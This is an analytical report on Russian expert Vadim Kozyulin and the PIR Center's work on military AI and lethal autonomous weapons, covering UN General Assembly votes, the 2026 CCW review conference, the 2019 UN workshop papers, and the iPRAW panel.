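According to Kozyulin's slides, 164 states supported the first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted in November 2023. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and eight states abstained, including China and Israel. Russia said the drafters had ignored the use of such weapons for legitimate defense, and that it saw no grounds for a treaty or a moratorium.

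Kozyulin's account of the following year contains several errors. He writes that the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, on military AI, on 2 December 2024, that the resolution called for a treaty by the end of 2026, and that the United States and Russia voted against it while China abstained. On that date the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on LAWS, 79/62, by 166 votes to 3, according to Longterm Wiki's *December 2024 UN General Assembly resolution*. It adopted 79/239 on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The 2026 deadline also comes from the debate on LAWS, where Secretary-General António Guterres had set it as a target.

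Kozyulin may have meant the American vote of 2025. That November, the United States joined Russia in opposing the next LAWS resolution, which the committee adopted by 156 votes to 5. Support rose again in 2026, to 163 states, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty.

### The talks in Geneva

General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, so Russia's opposition has mattered more at the CCW, which decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, the GGE had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" on LAWS (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report*). It finished in September 2026 with a report. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls that report heavily watered down and blames both countries.

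The decision then passed to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres urged the delegates to move toward a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". By the middle of the week, 98 states supported such an instrument, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

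Løvold, a critic of the outcome, describes how the text became weaker. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On the last night its supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on Saturday, 21 November, the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

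AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result more favorably, as a commitment to develop rules by 2028. States did make that commitment, but any state can still prevent the rules from becoming binding. Russia got the wording it wanted and kept the subject in the forum it prefers. Kozyulin ended his section on LAWS by asking whether states need binding rules and which ones, and that question is still unanswered.

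The outcome also bears on the claim, made by both experts and Russia, that the CCW is the best forum. Their best argument is that the main military powers take part in it. But the consensus rule lets any one of those powers block a decision, as Creutz (2026) points out in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Malov warned in 2024 against a long and inconclusive process, and Kozyulin saw "a certain stagnation" in April 2026. Neither attributes the lack of progress to the veto that Russia has used.

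Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. They have a precedent in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which a group of states negotiated outside the CCW. Malov objects that another such treaty would split up the UN's disarmament work. A more serious problem is that it would bind only the states that joined. Russia and Ukraine stayed out of the 2008 convention, and both have used cluster munitions since 2022.

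## With whom abroad has it discussed military AI?

Specialists from different countries also meet outside the official talks in Geneva, in track-two dialogue, where they don't formally represent their governments. The PIR Center has decades of experience with such talks on nuclear weapons but much less on AI. Kozyulin wrote a paper for a UN workshop in 2019 and sat on a German-run panel from 2020 to 2022. He and Tseshkovskaya joined another group in 2023. Most of the Center's other foreign contacts have been about nuclear policy.

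### The 2019 workshop at the United Nations

In August 2019 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and two American organizations, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center, held a two-day workshop at UN headquarters in New York, with Swiss funding. Experts from governments, companies and universities attended. The organizers published a summary and three discussion papers as *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Kozyulin wrote the Russian paper, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote the American one. The third came from the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a non-governmental body in Beijing, and is credited to Wu Jinhuai in the introduction. In their foreword, the organizers thank Kozyulin for his paper but don't say whether he attended the workshop.

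His paper covers Russia's own weapons in more detail than his other work on the arms race does. He explains that the Russian military spoke of robotics until around 2017, when it began to use the term "artificial intelligence". The paper describes three generations of combat robots. The first runs on fixed software or remote control and needs orderly surroundings. The second has sensors and can adapt. The third has an AI control system and in 2019 existed only as laboratory models.

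The army aimed for more than this. A program adopted in 2000 produced only experimental models, but a later plan called for about 30% of Russian military equipment to be remotely controlled by 2025. Kozyulin also describes the Lancet, an attack drone that its maker, Kalashnikov, presented as able to find and strike an assigned target on its own. Russia has since used it heavily in Ukraine.

He writes that Russian arms makers, trying to catch up after two decades of neglect, treated drone swarms as a purely technical task. He adds that rivalry with other states gave the military a reason to "postpone moral considerations", and that Russian civil society paid little attention to human control over weapons.

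Kozyulin also argues that military AI increasingly comes from commercial companies, because software that steers a driverless car or recognizes images is just as useful in a weapon. This favored the United States and China over Russia, where state institutes accounted for 72% of research spending and almost no technology passed between the defense and civilian sectors. But he thought it also put companies at risk, because commercial satellites become justifiable targets in a war if an army relies on them. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat gave much the same warning at the UN about satellites that were helping Ukraine.

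Jennifer Spindel, the American political scientist who wrote the introduction, credits Kozyulin with a concern about "hyperwar", meaning combat too fast for people to control. The word is in Scharre's paper, and he took it from other American writers. Kozyulin instead makes his usual argument about time pressure and adds that threat assessment may pass to a machine without any military or political decision, as a "purely technical unwitting" step.

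This is more convincing than his prediction elsewhere that governments will knowingly hand over strategic decisions, because it could happen without anyone choosing it. For example, an upgrade to a warning system might filter out the doubtful signals an officer used to see. Kozyulin also reports resistance to AI within the Russian military establishment. Vasily Burenok, president of the Russian Academy of Missile and Artillery Sciences, thought AI should only prepare information for commanders, because no algorithm could suit every combat situation.

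Kozyulin calls international regulation "clearly needed", but his proposals are modest. He wants an agreed definition of military AI and more transparency. States would publish data on their new unmanned weapons, report demonstrations of them and give notice of certain military activities. His model is the Vienna Document, under which states in Europe, North America and Central Asia agreed to exchange data on their armed forces. It covers things inspectors can count, such as tanks and aircraft, but a count of unmanned vehicles would not show how autonomous they are.

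### Where the three authors agreed and differed

All three authors expected AI to speed up war, perhaps beyond human control. Scharre compared the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American stocks down nearly 10% within minutes. Stock exchanges now suspend trading when prices move too fast, but no equivalent authority can halt a war. The Chinese paper predicted "flash wars" in which autonomous systems fight each other because people react too slowly.

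Spindel also writes that the authors saw promise in AI for nuclear early warning, but their papers barely support this. Scharre thinks accurate warning would be stabilizing, but he doubts that AI could provide it, because surprise attacks are too rare to supply enough training data. The Chinese paper doesn't discuss the subject.

The papers differed most on how much choice states have. Kozyulin thought that nobody could stop the development of military AI and that Russia could not risk economizing on it, since savings now might mean a catastrophic defeat later. Scharre wrote that "technology is not destiny". He saw no traditional arms race, in which countries spend ever more on battleships or nuclear weapons, but he worried that states would rush untested systems into service. The Chinese paper predicted an "algorithm race" between the leading powers and considered an agreement to limit it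 unlikely because relations between them were so poor.

Spending since 2019 supports Kozyulin to some extent. That year he cited a plan by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to invest up to $2 billion in AI over about five years. He later reported a much larger figure for Project Maven alone. But growing budgets show only that governments chose to compete, and those governments could still agree to limit particular uses of AI.

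Kozyulin expected machines to gradually displace human responsibility, while Scharre thought armies would still need people, because the AI of the time did narrow tasks well but failed abruptly in unfamiliar conditions. Today's models are far more general, which weakens his argument, though an enemy can still try to deceive them.

Scharre's main remedy was better testing, which armies already have reason to want because a weapon they can't control is of little use to them. That gives it a practical advantage over Kozyulin's plan, which depends on rivals sharing information. Scharre thought controls on AI as a whole were unrealistic but that limits on some military uses might work. The Chinese paper calls for a legal framework, mostly by listing questions that states should answer, such as who is accountable when an AI weapon does unlawful damage.

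According to the workshop summary by Melanie Sisson of the Stimson Center, participants generally agreed that several kinds of governance would be necessary, but not on whether existing law was sufficient. They recommended common terminology, better training, and a place for private companies on the committees that review weapons, but they didn't produce a joint plan. Sisson doesn't attribute views to individuals, so it is unclear whether Kozyulin's paper changed anyone's mind.

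### The Berlin panel

Kozyulin had longer contact with foreign experts through the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW). Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a research institute in Berlin, ran the panel with money from the German Foreign Office. The panel began in March 2017 and aimed to provide expertise to the GGE. Its members included engineers, lawyers, political scientists and military analysts from several countries. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan of SWP headed the project, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law. Members met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so Kozyulin's part in the discussions is not public.

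He did the research on Russia for iPRAW's *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021). Binxin Zhang researched China, Heigo Sato researched Japan, and Lydia Wachs researched the United States, as well as Germany together with the European Union. The report describes Russia's AI strategies as mainly civilian and says private companies play a minor role compared with state-backed ones such as Sberbank, a bank that has helped lead AI policy. It also cites a 2012 law on testing prototypes of military equipment. Russia told the GGE that these tests assess whether a weapon can comply with IHL, including the rule of distinction.

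The panel found few national rules that dealt directly with LAWS. It concluded that existing ways of testing AI weren't good enough for systems whose failure could kill people, and recommended that states share their methods for reviewing weapons. It also warned that export controls designed for hardware don't work well for software. Kozyulin's 2019 transparency proposal doesn't work well for software either.

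The panel went further than Kozyulin on regulation. Its *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021) recommended rules centered on human control over the use of force. The panel had told the GGE in 2019, before Kozyulin joined, that this was a better starting point than defining autonomy (iPRAW, 2019). This approach avoids his objection that it is hard to define what a ban would cover. If the rules cover how people use a weapon, states needn't first agree on whether it is autonomous, though they would still have to agree on how much control is enough.

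Kozyulin was on the panel when he argued against a ban at the Moscow seminar in March 2022. The PIR Center introduced him as an iPRAW participant in its announcement of that seminar. The panel sought consensus on its recommendations but let members express their own views, so he may not have supported every recommendation.

They were closer on human dignity. The 2021 report on national rules raises the question of whether a calculation from sensor data can ever justify killing someone. Kozyulin spoke at a Red Cross round table on whether autonomous weapons threaten human dignity. Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, also spoke there. The ICRC program lists Kozyulin as a PIR Center consultant, which dates the event to 2021 or later.

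After Russia invaded Ukraine, researchers with a leading role in the panel wrote in a 2022 SWP paper that it was hard to see how the CCW's GGE could reach agreement while Russia refused to expand international law, and asked whether other forums might do better. Kozyulin, however, still prefers the CCW.

The panel had announced by August 2021 that it would close in June 2022, so the war didn't cut it short. The PIR Center says Kozyulin helped prepare the panel's final report in 2022, but doesn't describe his contribution or the report's recommendations.

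### The International AI Weapons Dialogue

The PIR Center lists Kozyulin and Tseshkovskaya as members, from 2023, of the International AI Weapons Dialogue, which it calls an international expert group. It doesn't name the organizer, the other members or any publication, and there appears to be no public record of the group's work or recommendations. Their membership suggests that both kept some foreign contacts on AI after the invasion.

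### Students from abroad

The PIR Center has also taught foreigners, though AI has usually been a small part of the teaching. Its main course, the International School on Global Security, began in 2001 as a summer school for young professionals from Russia and other former Soviet states. Classes were in Russian, for people left out of the mostly English-language debate on nonproliferation, and the early lecturers included Americans.

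The April 2019 session, in Zvenigorod near Moscow, is the best documented one from before the war that included AI. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Can a New Generation of Experts Restore Nuclear Security?* (2019) describes students from across Russia, Central Asia and the Caucasus. One participant, Ana Livia Esteves from Brazil, expected to learn about nuclear nonproliferation and was surprised to learn about AI and new weapons too. The article describes a debate about whether nuclear weapons make the world safer, but not the lessons on AI. Carnegie funded the Center and had reason to present the school favorably.

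The Center's closest educational tie with the United States was a dual master's degree with MGIMO and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California. The degree covered global security, nuclear policy and the nonproliferation of weapons of mass destruction, so it counts as part of the Center's nuclear work.

The PIR Center still lists this degree among its main educational projects but doesn't say whether the program admits students. It probably doesn't, because Middlebury announced in August 2025 that it would wind down the Monterey institute's graduate programs, and the international security degree that Orlov founded in 2024 has no American partner. There is no public confirmation of when the last students enrolled.

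### Foreign ties since February 2022

Russian-American contacts became harder after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In 2019 Orlov told Carnegie that even in "dark ages" young experts should meet, so that they could resume the conversation years later. By the time Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the grants that paid for the PIR Center's talks with American nuclear experts had run out. The center still lists support for Russian-American dialogue on global security as an aim, but it has published no evidence of bilateral talks on AI since the invasion.

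The war didn't end all such contact between the two countries. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in India, have brought together non-government experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. According to GCSP's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), the group discussed AI in nuclear command and control in Geneva in December 2023 and again online in June 2024. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) counts four in-person meetings between 2022 and 2024. The topic is very close to Kozyulin's, but it is not known whether anyone from the PIR Center took part.

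The Center has shown more interest in non-Western partners. It studies how the BRICS states could cooperate on global security and whether Russia and China could hold a dialogue on it. The same research program covers AI as a separate topic, but the Center has announced no joint work on military AI with experts from China or other BRICS countries. Kozyulin's work has appeared alongside that of Chinese experts in the 2019 workshop papers and the Berlin panel's report, but the UN or Western institutions organized those projects.
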